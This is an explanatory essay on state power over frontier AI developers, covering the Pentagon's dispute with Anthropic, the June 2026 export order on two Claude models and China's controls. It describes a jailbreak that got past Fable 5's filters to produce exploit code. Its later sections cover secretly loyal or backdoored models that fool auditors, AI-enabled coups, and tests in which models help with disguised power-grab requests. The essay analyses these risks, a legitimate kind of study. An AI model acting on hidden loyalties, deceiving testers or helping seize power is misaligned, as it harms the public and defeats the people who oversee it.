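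An officer can use the same search to find everyone who visited a bomb-maker or everyone who went to a protest, just by changing the address. Safeguards therefore have to cover each search as well as the database. A legitimate search needs a specific suspected crime or threat, approval from someone outside the agency, and a record that a court can inspect later. Amodei also proposes that anyone facing government action should have access to AI at least as capable as the AI the government uses against them. That would help a person challenge a wrong accusation, but not someone who never learns that they are on a list.

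### The June 2026 order and emergency production law

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on AI, which Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei welcomed as an incremental step towards a greater role for government. An executive order can direct federal agencies, but it can't create new duties for private companies unless Congress has already given the president that power. Congress has passed no general law requiring developers to submit frontier models for approval, and the administration's framework for reviewing them is voluntary.

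A company that needs export licences or hopes for government contracts may not feel free to refuse a voluntary review. To make reviews fair, officials should give every developer the same published tests and have to explain a bad result. The administration's framework is confidential, so it is hard to check whether its reviews meet this standard. Amodei's proposal for mandatory testing includes protection against political favouritism. Without such protection, an official could delay a critic's model for months while a competitor's went on sale.

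The Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War, lets the president direct scarce materials, demand information about an industry, and make companies fill defence orders before other orders. Trump and Biden both used it in the Covid pandemic to get medical supplies. In October 2023 Biden used the power to demand information when he ordered AI developers to report their safety tests for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office.

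In a severe emergency, a president could use the act to give the military first access to a data centre's computing power. Proper use would require an actual shortage, fair payment and an end date. Without these conditions, a president could take scarce chips from one developer and direct them to a favoured competitor. It's less clear whether the act could force a company to make a product it doesn't want to sell, such as a model without its usual restrictions. A court nearly had to decide this in February 2026, when Amodei said the Pentagon had threatened to use the act against Anthropic, but the Pentagon used its power as a customer instead.

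### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2024 the US military began using Claude in connection with its operations, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic's contracts prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, told his staff to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Hegseth met Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave him three days to accept the new terms. Anthropic refused on February 26.

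The next day Trump and Hegseth told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products permanently, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. Within hours of the ban, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon and said that the deal also ruled out mass surveillance of Americans. On March 3 Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the Pentagon then ordered the removal of Anthropic's products from its systems within 180 days.

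Hegseth relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, which reached opposite conclusions. It sued in California over his use of section 3252, a defence procurement statute, and in Washington over his use of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures in March. Her *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling* found that the company was given no notice or chance to respond, and that the Pentagon hadn't considered less intrusive measures, which Congress required it to do. In August, she ruled for Anthropic on all but one of its claims. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) called the government's record "slim" and concluded that officials wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising them and had no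 real basis to think it would sabotage its model.

The appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the Supply Chain Security Act on September 25, two to one. The majority accepted that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The judges disagreed over whether a supply chain risk requires bad intent. The act covers someone who might "sabotage" a system or "otherwise manipulate" it to deny its use. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully control, and "deny" to mean decline to allow. On that reading, a company's motives don't matter. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had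 aimed the law at hostile and deceptive actors, not at contractors who openly enforce their terms.

Both decisions stood in late 2026. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed pro-government panels in three major cases since 2018.

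The Pentagon has a good argument about reliability. A commander can't have software refuse an order mid-operation, and voters chose the government, not Anthropic, to decide how the country fights. But that argument justifies buying a different model, as Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court in May, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The argument doesn't explain why a company that makes army boots shouldn't use Claude for its accounts. The breadth of the February ban is the best evidence that the government meant to punish Anthropic, and the White House's negotiations in April to use Mythos make the security claim harder to believe.

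CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, warns that the Washington ruling could let the government coerce other suppliers. CCIA has an interest in the matter, but Henderson raised much the same concern. If the ruling stands, any company that openly refuses to allow certain military uses of its product risks a label originally meant for foreign saboteurs. Some companies will presumably decide not to limit military use at all.

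### China's system

The Chinese government has similar powers, but courts and elections do little to restrain them. Communist Party rules call for a party cell in any company with at least three party members, and company law requires the company to support it. The state also buys small stakes in companies, with special rights attached. In 2021, a state-backed investor took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to name one of its three directors. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to assist intelligence work.

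Since August 2023, companies that offer chatbots to the Chinese public have had to register them and pass a security assessment. The assessment covers some ordinary risks, such as fraud and privacy, but the rules also require answers to reflect "core socialist values". Because the assessment includes loyalty to the ruling party, officials can easily use it to block a model whose makers displease them.

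Chinese data law protects people from companies much better than from the state. The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 gives citizens rights over data that companies hold, much as European law does, but leaves broad exceptions for public bodies. Companies need official approval to send important data abroad. A state can reasonably object to a company exporting millions of citizens' records, but the rules also give it a way to discipline the company. Regulators began investigating the taxi app Didi two days after it sold shares in New York in 2021, reportedly against their wishes, and later fined it about $1.2 billion. They found real violations, but the timing suggests the share sale also mattered.

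Police in Xinjiang used merged databases to choose whom to investigate, even without modern AI. In 2019 Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a police app from the region and found that it connected to a system combining records of people's movements, phones, electricity use and relationships. The system flagged people for behaviour as ordinary as using too much electricity, and officers then investigated them. Some of the people they investigated ended up in detention camps. The police needed a great many officers to collect the information and visit people. Current AI models could do much of the reading and sorting.

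China uses subsidies and pressure on companies to build up its own chip industry. In 2024 it set up its third national chip fund, worth 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). In 2025, regulators told large technology companies to stop buying certain Nvidia chips that the US government still allowed them to import. Faisal reports that Nvidia has now stopped selling its licensed H200s to China, although it sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips there last quarter. Subsidising domestic suppliers is a normal response to the threat of losing foreign supplies, and the United States also subsidises its own chip factories. But if an official makes a developer use Huawei's weaker chips, that developer is at a disadvantage that a better-connected competitor might avoid.

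China's government restricts technology exports. In 2020, it added recommendation algorithms to the list of technologies that need an export licence, which let it block any sale of TikTok's algorithm. In January 2026, its commerce ministry began examining whether Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI start-up that had moved from China to Singapore, broke export rules. American newspapers reported in 2025 that Chinese officials had also advised leading AI researchers not to visit the United States, and that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports.

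Chinese authorities can ban people from leaving the country without telling them in advance, and challenges rarely succeed. A Chinese researcher without a passport has much less room to refuse a project than an American researcher, who can join a competitor or move abroad, as many have done. Any state can reasonably stop an engineer from selling military secrets, but to do that fairly it needs a narrow list of secrets, evidence about the particular person, and a court that can overrule officials.

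## What happened when the US restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026?

US officials had restricted AI chips for years, but in June 2026 they used export law to cut off access to Anthropic's two best AI models, which went offline worldwide as a result. This was the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client advisory from the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

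### From release to return

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners, who used it to defend software. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic deliberately made the classifiers strict enough to block many harmless requests too, so that they were less likely to miss a dangerous one.

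At 5:21 p.m. that Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* reported that Lutnick also threatened criminal charges. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

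Bloomberg published the letter on June 16. Two days later four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions about it. On June 23 one of Anthropic's customers, Legion LegalTech, sued the government. Legion is based in San Jose and makes software for lawyers, but some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

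On June 26 Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 the same day but, at the White House's request, only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed, but wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default.

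Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both Anthropic models on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the government also cleared a wider release of GPT-5.6 about a week later, after the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, had examined it.

### Can answering a question be an export?

American export controls mostly work through public rules, so a company can look up whether its product needs a licence for a given country. In an "is informed" letter, the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction, and the requirement applies at once. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to firms that sell chips and chipmaking machines to China, and has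 often followed them with public restrictions. Lutnick's letter covered every foreigner, while those letters concern particular customers.

He cited two provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act lets the department put interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.
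- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

Neither fits the order well. The act calls for consultation between agencies and public notice before the department identifies an emerging technology, and the House members asked whether Lutnick had skipped this step (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)). The military intelligence rule covers particular countries, but the order required a licence worldwide, for a Norwegian hospital as much as for a Chinese spy agency. Mayer Brown accepts that foreign spies might well want models this good at hacking, but knows of no precedent for using that risk to justify a worldwide requirement.

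The harder legal question is what Anthropic was exporting. An export normally has to leave the country, but the regulations also cover "deemed exports". If an engineer in Texas shows controlled source code to an Indian colleague in the same office, the law treats this as an export to India. The rule applies only when someone releases technology or source code to a foreigner.

Someone who uses Fable 5 sends a prompt over the internet and gets an answer back, but never sees the weights, design or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which the department explained that merely having potential access to technology doesn't count as a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. The department also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting people use software remotely is not an export, and those opinions were still on its website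 in June. The House's bill on remote access also suggests that House members thought the department lacked this power, though legislatures sometimes pass laws only to remove doubt.

The government could respond that access amounts to release because a foreign laboratory can use it for distillation. Harvard Law Review compares this to ordinary software. A determined engineer can partly reconstruct a program's source code from the version that customers run, but the regulations don't treat giving a foreigner that version as a deemed export.

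Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, suggests instead that the model's answers might be controlled technology. The regulations count information needed to develop or use a controlled item as technology. If hacking tools are controlled, an answer that helps build one might be too, and the model plainly releases its answers to the user. This theory avoids the problem of release, but it supports a ban on certain answers much better than a ban on the whole model, and Lutnick restricted the whole model. The weights would be the easiest thing to control, because they are the technology itself. But they never leave Anthropic's servers, so controlling them would affect some of Anthropic's foreign staff and none of its customers.

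Rozenshtein called the legal authority plausible the day before the letter became public. The published text made that authority look weaker, mainly because of the provision about military intelligence. A US agency may reinterpret its own rules, but courts normally expect it to acknowledge the change and give reasons. Lutnick "gave no basis" for why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg story reprinted by News Times as *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026).

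No court has settled the matter. Legion dropped its suit after it regained access, as its lawyers confirm in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The department can therefore use the same theory again without having had to defend it.

### Was the danger real?

The order followed a report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a jailbreak, a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

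The government had a reasonable case for acting. Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and one of its main suppliers, had little to gain from inventing a problem. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that reviewers at the National Security Agency were worried too. Rozenshtein reports the account of David Sacks, who used to run AI policy at the White House. Sacks said that officials first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, that Anthropic refused, and that the order was a reluctant last resort.

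A jailbreak of Fable 5 was alarming because Fable 5 was Mythos 5 with filters. Anthropic said Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. An official who learned of one way around the filters couldn't be sure that nobody would find a more serious one over the weekend, and a public rule would have taken months.

Anthropic disputed nearly all of this. On the night of the order, it replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence and that the jailbreak was narrow, meaning it unlocked one kind of task rather than hacking in general. It said that thousands of hours of testing had found no way to switch off the safeguards for all kinds of tasks. Anthropic also doubted that any developer could make a model completely resistant to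 jailbreaks, and argued that the government's standard would stop almost all new releases if it applied to everyone. That last argument goes a bit far, since a model with stronger hacking abilities behind its filters could reasonably face a stricter standard.

Anthropic published more telling evidence on June 30, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It had given the same task to eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all of them could write the same demonstration attack. If this is right, the jailbreak gave an attacker nothing new. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and the government hasn't published its evidence.

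Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but interrupts harmless programming work more often. Anthropic reports that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were already that strong, the danger on June 12 was probably smaller than Sacks suggested.

A brief stop for Fable 5 still looks defensible, given how little anyone could verify that Friday. The restriction on Mythos 5 is much harder to defend. Amazon had found a way past Fable's filters, but the Glasswing partners, whom Anthropic had vetted, were already using a version with fewer filters. Cutting them off took a defensive tool away from people who were repairing software. More than 100 security researchers protested that the ban was hampering legitimate work, according to Baran.

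Some people suspected the order was revenge, because the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic a few months earlier. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, and the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on comparable models. The limits on GPT-5.6 two weeks later weaken this suspicion, since OpenAI had no such feud with the Pentagon. They don't rule it out, because OpenAI got a request before its launch, while Anthropic got an order with criminal penalties three days after its own.

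### One signature

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, answered questions about the order at a House hearing in July (S&P Global, 2026). The departments of State, Defense and Energy review export licence applications, but Kessler said that an "is informed" letter doesn't need their formal approval, and that this one hadn't gone through an interagency review. Asked whether his bureau had analysed the models itself, he said that CAISI does such assessments. He denied that the order was "based on a phone call", but wouldn't confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House.

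So one cabinet member could, in an evening, make a company withdraw a product used around the world, without a public hearing or a written explanation of the danger. The courts and Congress had little to do with the reversal, since no judge had ruled and the House members had only asked questions. The order ended because Anthropic reached an understanding with the department. Anthropic promised to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use, and work with the government on how it releases current and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic fell short or circumstances changed.

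The quick reversal counts in the government's favour, since officials who only wanted control could have dragged out the talks. The government also had a practical reason to hurry. Rozenshtein notes that a long ban on a frontier model could have shaken confidence in the whole American AI industry. That risk limits a government's power to restrict models, but the limit depends on how much economic damage an administration is willing to accept.

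For four days in late June, the government also decided who could use Mythos 5. Lutnick's exemption covered organisations named in an annex to his letter, and he could change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Organisations that wanted the previous Mythos model in April had to persuade Anthropic, but now they also had to persuade a cabinet member. The government kept some influence over access after the controls ended. That day, Anthropic wrote that it was still coordinating with the government to restore Mythos 5 to its other Glasswing partners in the US and abroad.

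An executive order of June 2 had set up a voluntary process in which companies can show the government a model up to 30 days before release. When a congressman asked what would make the next laboratory come forward, Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they didn't. The prospect of such limits makes the process considerably less voluntary than the order describes.

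Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained at the hearing that private letters to single companies were replacing rules that apply to everyone. According to Mayer Brown, existing regulations already allow the department to publish technical limits for the models that worry it, which would be less arbitrary because every developer would know in advance what triggers a restriction. Outsiders still know little about how officials make these decisions. Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* reported that an ethics watchdog sued around the beginning of September for records of what it called a "secret de facto regulatory regime" for frontier models.

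### What customers and allies concluded

The order applied to US allies as well as adversaries. Britain's AI Security Institute was testing the two models when it lost access, even though it had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. Allied governments and companies had no warning and no contractual remedy. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that access to frontier AI is a privilege that the producing country can withdraw within days, even from allies.

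The immediate harm was probably modest for most customers. They had used Fable 5 for only three days, and could go back to Opus 4.8 or switch to another company. Legion told the court that the harm to its business was "existential", but a plaintiff asking for urgent relief has a strong incentive to describe it that way. Foreign governments worried more about the precedent. If hospitals and power companies come to rely on frontier models to find flaws in their systems, a sudden withdrawal could leave them exposed while attackers keep using whatever tools they have.

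Almost none of these countries can afford to build a replacement, because the cost of training a leading model rises by a factor of 2 to 3.5 every year. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend a mix of cheaper protections. Governments could negotiate guarantees of access, run models on computers they control, pool resources with their neighbours and keep open-weight models in reserve. Washington can't switch off a model that a ministry has already downloaded, but the strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so a government that relies on them may face political pressure from the United States. A guarantee of access also lasts only as long as the American government is willing to honour it, and Lutnick had reserved the right to change his mind.

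Greenberg Traurig advised clients to find every tool that might send requests to a restricted model, including tools that switch to the newest model automatically, and to work out which foreign employees used them. It also advised them to prepare a substitute model and check that their contracts allowed it. A substitute from another American developer would keep a business running if the government again restricted only one developer, but not if it restricted all of them.

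## How could AI let a few people rule without others' cooperation?

Lutnick's order against Anthropic took only one signature, but the company's staff had to carry it out. If they had refused, the government would have needed prosecutors and judges to force them. Rulers and chief executives have always depended on soldiers, officials, workers and taxpayers, who can refuse. In August 1991 the leaders of a coup in Moscow wanted an elite KGB unit to storm the Russian parliament building. Its officers refused, and the coup collapsed on its third day.

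If AI could do these people's jobs, a government or a company would no longer need their consent. That would make both the company route and the state route to concentrated power much more dangerous.

### How many people have to say yes

Suppose a plan to seize power needs 100 helpers, and each independently has a 5% chance of refusing. The chance that all 100 comply is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If AI takes over most of the jobs and the plan needs only five people, the chance that all of them comply is 0.95⁵, or about 77%.

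The example exaggerates the effect by making every helper essential. If any 90 of the 100 are enough, the chance that at least 90 will cooperate is about 99%, even without AI. Rulers usually have more helpers than they need, and they can punish or replace those who refuse.

The example also ignores that people watch one another when deciding whether to refuse. Refusing is much less risky for a soldier who has just seen the next unit go home than for one who expects everyone else to fire. Refusals therefore come in clusters, which makes it more likely that a plan meets none. If the 100 helpers always decided alike, the chance that all of them comply would be 95%. But when people do refuse, they may all refuse at once, and a ruler can't quickly replace a whole army.

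Copies of an AI model share the same weights, so if one copy accepts an order, nearly all of them probably will. Likewise, if a model reliably refused illegal orders, a ruler's whole army of copies would refuse them. AI therefore moves much of the power to refuse from the people who carry out orders to the people who decide how the model behaves.

Human disobedience doesn't always protect democracy. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives the example of the Chilean president Salvador Allende, whose coalition won 44% of the vote in March 1973. Six months later the armed forces defected and overthrew him, and he could do little to stop them. Machines that obeyed only lawful orders might have saved his government. The political scientist Milan Svolik has explained why rulers both need and fear their armed forces, and *Compute-Sovereignty Capture*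 (2026) applies his work to AI. AI lets a ruler do more, but the ruler comes to depend on the companies that supply it.

### Loyal AI, hidden loyalties and exclusive access

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar worked out the argument in most detail in April 2025, in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). (Forethought is a research institute that studies the effects of very advanced AI.) They assume AI that surpasses the best human experts at designing weapons, hacking, strategy and persuasion, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. Models are already close to the best humans at hacking, but no army has robots like that. The danger comes from three risk factors, and each works differently for a head of government and for a company's leaders:

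| Risk factor | Head of government | Company leaders |
|---|---|---|
| AI openly loyal to the person in charge | Insists that military and civil service AI put the leader's orders first | Replace engineers with AI that follows any legal instruction |
| AI with a hidden loyalty | Has officials plant the loyalty in a project the government controls | Have their AI staff plant it in the next model |
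| Exclusive access to the strongest AI | Demands the best models on security grounds | Keep the best model and use it without monitoring |

Open loyalty could come about without anyone planning a coup. A president who is commander-in-chief has a legitimate reason to want military systems to follow his orders. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a government rushes to buy robot soldiers during a crisis and has them trained to obey both the law and the president, without settling which comes first when the two conflict. In a company, managers might reject extra ethical limits on their AI engineers because they would slow the work. The AI engineers would then help with anything legal, which may well include planting a hidden loyalty.

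A hidden loyalty could spread from one model to the next. For example, a chief executive could tell obedient AI workers to train a model that secretly serves him. That model could help train its successor to have the same loyalty, and eventually a defence ministry could buy a later model that still has it. Military testing might be too late to catch the loyalty, because the model would be trying to pass. Forethought thinks company leaders are the most likely to do this, since they control the training.

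*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* offers some evidence for this step. It reports that people can already train hidden loyalties into open-weight models without auditors noticing, if the auditors see only the models' answers. It also describes a publicly available frontier model that looked up one particular person's views before answering some political questions. Neither example comes close to deceiving an army. Dave Banerjee, in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, thinks defenders have structural advantages, though much work remains. He distinguishes loyalties by how often they affect the model and how far they specify its actions in advance. A loyalty that makes a model do one thing after one password should be easier to hide than one that makes it look for any chance to help its master, but a coup would probably need the second kind.

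Exclusive access to the strongest AI matters even if neither the army nor the civil service uses much AI. Companies already hold back their strongest models, and executives could demand a version without safeguards or logs. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI project could run 1 to 10 billion copies of a human-level system. Working around the clock, about five times as long as people do, they would equal 5 to 50 billion workers. This assumes that AI will get as much work out of its computing as a human brain does, which is a guess. Whoever had such a workforce would also find it much easier to plant loyalties that nobody else could detect.

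### From an advantage to a coup

Forethought describes four ways to seize power with military AI. The systems may be designed to obey one person, or they may have a hidden loyalty. Someone with far better hacking tools may take them over, which is easier if one developer's AI designed most of them and they share the same flaws. Or someone may secretly build a new force, for example by converting a company's robot factories to make small armed drones. Only the last method works against a state whose army still consists of people.

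Someone plotting a coup wouldn't have to automate the whole army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the other units didn't intervene. There were more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but hardly any in mature democracies, where soldiers are loyal to the institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. This record shows how much coups depend on cooperation, but we can't use it to estimate how often machines would replace that cooperation.

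The scenarios without robots are easier to believe because they extend something that already happens. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* cites research finding that most democratic decline in recent decades has come from elected leaders removing limits on their own power. Governments also have many legal powers that they rarely use because they lack staff. With cheap AI labour, a leader could enforce every minor rule against opponents and leave supporters alone, and no official would be there to leak the instructions.

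AI could also weaken resistance to a coup by changing what people expect others to do. In another of Forethought's scenarios, most officers rely on the same AI adviser. The plotters hack it so that it tells all the officers at once that the coup has wide support and has practically succeeded. An officer who would have resisted alongside others may give up if he believes he is alone.

### The proposed safeguards

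Forethought's proposals address each risk factor:

- **Open loyalty:** AI systems should follow the law, and no single person should command enough autonomous weapons to stage a coup. Orders could go through many human officers who each control a few machines, or need approval from several people. More tentatively, Forethought suggests that autonomous weapons should never fire on citizens at home.
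- **Hidden loyalty:** Auditors should see a model's internals, training data and, ideally, code. Separate teams should control separate stages of training. Developers should also store a digital fingerprint of each finished model, so that any later tampering shows.
- **Exclusive access:** Strategic abilities should go to the public where possible. More dangerous ones should go to several independent groups, such as auditors and legislators from all major parties, and someone should log and review their use.

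Armies should also buy AI from several developers. Political scientists have found that dividing a country's forces makes seizing power harder, but *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* argues that dividing control of computers helps only if no single coalition can block every way of recovering control. Buying drones from three makers gives much less protection than it seems to if all three rely on one company's model.

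A leader strong enough to stage a coup may also be strong enough to remove the safeguards against one. Forethought accepts this, but expects many potential plotters to be opportunists who would take power if they had an easy chance but wouldn't spend years removing safeguards first. It also argues that almost everyone has an interest in rules against coups while no one knows who will be in a position to stage one. Both points are plausible, but no data supports them. Forethought also argues that a government can't change a supplier's contract terms on its own. The Pentagon couldn't change Anthropic's terms, but it could punish the company and sign with OpenAI instead.

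### Would the AI refuse?

Researchers have begun to test whether models refuse to help people gain power. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 American and Chinese models on 576 requests that would shift power. The models refused 3% of requests that would give the user power at nobody's expense, 14.5% of those that would only reduce someone else's power, and 24% of those that would transfer power from someone else to the user. For transfers to the user, the refusal rate rose from 14% when one person would lose power to 41% when a whole society would. Averaged across all types of request, refusal rates ranged from about 1% for one model to 35% for another.

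Models treat a power grab against a society as worse, but on average they still helped with most such requests. This result doesn't show how often they would help with a coup, because the requests named no illegal methods and some of the ambitions were ordinary, such as a promotion that displaces the boss. Martorell and colleagues also switched off the models' reasoning and sent each request only once.

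Disguised requests are a bigger problem. In *The Dictatorship Eval*, Andrew Hall found that some models refused authoritarian requests when he asked directly, but all of them complied when he hid the request in code. Much of the work behind a takeover would look innocent even without a disguise. For example, a coup planner needs to know which roads are open, but so does anyone organizing a parade. A government could also order a version with different training, so tests of public models are better evidence of the help private plotters could get than of the help a president could get.

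Training AI to follow the law has another weakness, because laws can be unjust and rulers can change them. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) objects that models routinely refuse to help people get around rules, even when an illegitimate authority imposed them. A usurper who controlled the legislature could use that obedience against everyone else. It is also unclear who should decide what the law means. If the AI follows the intentions of whoever wrote the law, those people gain enormous power. If it defers completely to a court, the judges could stage a coup, which they can't do today because soldiers would ignore a court that suddenly claimed to run the country. An AI that interprets the text for itself may be misled by a loophole. Forethought has no full answer, and recommends testing models on huge numbers of strange cases before anyone depends on them.

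### The slower path

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose their influence over governments and companies through many ordinary decisions, without anyone planning a coup. People have this influence partly because they vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need them as workers, soldiers, officials and taxpayers. Replacing staff with cheaper AI saves a company money and gives a ministry faster decisions, so each change looks sensible to whoever makes it. But together these changes leave institutions with less reason to act on what people want.

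The effects then reinforce one another. Companies with few human employees can spend their profits on lobbying, governments that depend on those companies write friendlier laws, and AI-generated news and entertainment shape what voters think of both. A few owners and officials might become extremely powerful as this happens, but Kulveit and colleagues have the broader worry that people in general, perhaps including those owners, could eventually lose control of the system.

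Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios leave out conflict. They include feedback that makes the problem worse but almost none that slows it down, as if people would lose their jobs and influence without organising. That is very unlikely given history, and large strikes or a change of government could change the course of events. *How to Count AIs* (2026) makes the related point that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

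A vote has force only because officials, police officers and soldiers accept the result. If AI has replaced most of them, whether the vote has force depends on whoever controls the AI. Resistance is also most effective while the government still needs the people who resist. This makes early resistance more important, but doesn't show that it will fail. Sienicki and Sienicki are right that concentrated power alone doesn't prove permanent disempowerment, because a proof must also explain why every attempt at correction would fail. Kulveit and colleagues give a plausible reason, but it is still a forecast.

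### Governments that live on oil

Oil-rich countries are the closest existing comparison. A government that taxes wages needs people to work, so it has a reason to educate them, keep them healthy and listen when they threaten to stop working, but one that sells oil can pay its police without asking most citizens for anything. Forethought expects taxes on AI companies to have a similar effect to oil revenue.

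Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on wages, and a general strike halves those taxes. The government loses 40% of its revenue, so it will probably negotiate. If AI companies pay most of the taxes and taxes on wages supply only 10% of revenue, the same strike costs the government 5%.

Governments are a long way from being able to replace taxes on people with taxes on AI, which would first have to become a much larger part of the economy. In 2024, individual income taxes and payroll taxes supplied more than four-fifths of US federal revenue. Anthropic's total revenue in the first half of 2026 was less than 1% of what the federal government collects in six months.

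The evidence from oil states is also mixed. Many are dictatorships, and several studies have linked oil income to less accountable government. But the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over long periods and reported in 2011 that growing reliance on oil didn't generally make them less democratic. Norway had strong democratic institutions when it found oil in 1969 and has kept them. This suggests that the institutions a country has before the money arrives matter a great deal.

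Even where the oil comparison holds, it could understate the danger. Oil can replace taxpayers, but an oil state still needs soldiers and officials, and AI might replace those too. The comparison could also overstate the danger, because many governments own their oil companies outright, while a private AI company might bargain hard with the government. People who lost influence wouldn't necessarily become poor. Several Gulf monarchies give their citizens public jobs and free healthcare and charge them no income tax, but those citizens have little say if the ruler decides to withdraw these benefits.

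### Watching everyone

A ruler who needs fewer people still has to stop everyone else from organising. In 1989 the East German secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff and roughly twice as many informers in a country of 16 million. Together they made up about one person in 60, yet the Stasi could read only a small part of what people wrote. AI can read nearly everything at a cost that many governments could afford. The information might come from companies. One expert in the survey by Saeri and colleagues imagined the three largest AI firms selling their data to a government for surveillance.

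The sociologist Mark Granovetter's 1978 model of crowds illustrates why such detailed knowledge would help a ruler. Suppose 100 people would each join a protest once enough others had joined. One person needs nobody else, the next needs one other, the next needs two, and so on up to 99. The first person goes out, the second follows, and soon all 100 are in the street. But if the police quietly detain the person who needed only one other, the first protester remains alone. Real crowds are less fragile, and the police would have to know whom to detain, though good surveillance might help them find out. A handful of arrests also takes less force and attracts less attention than a massacre.

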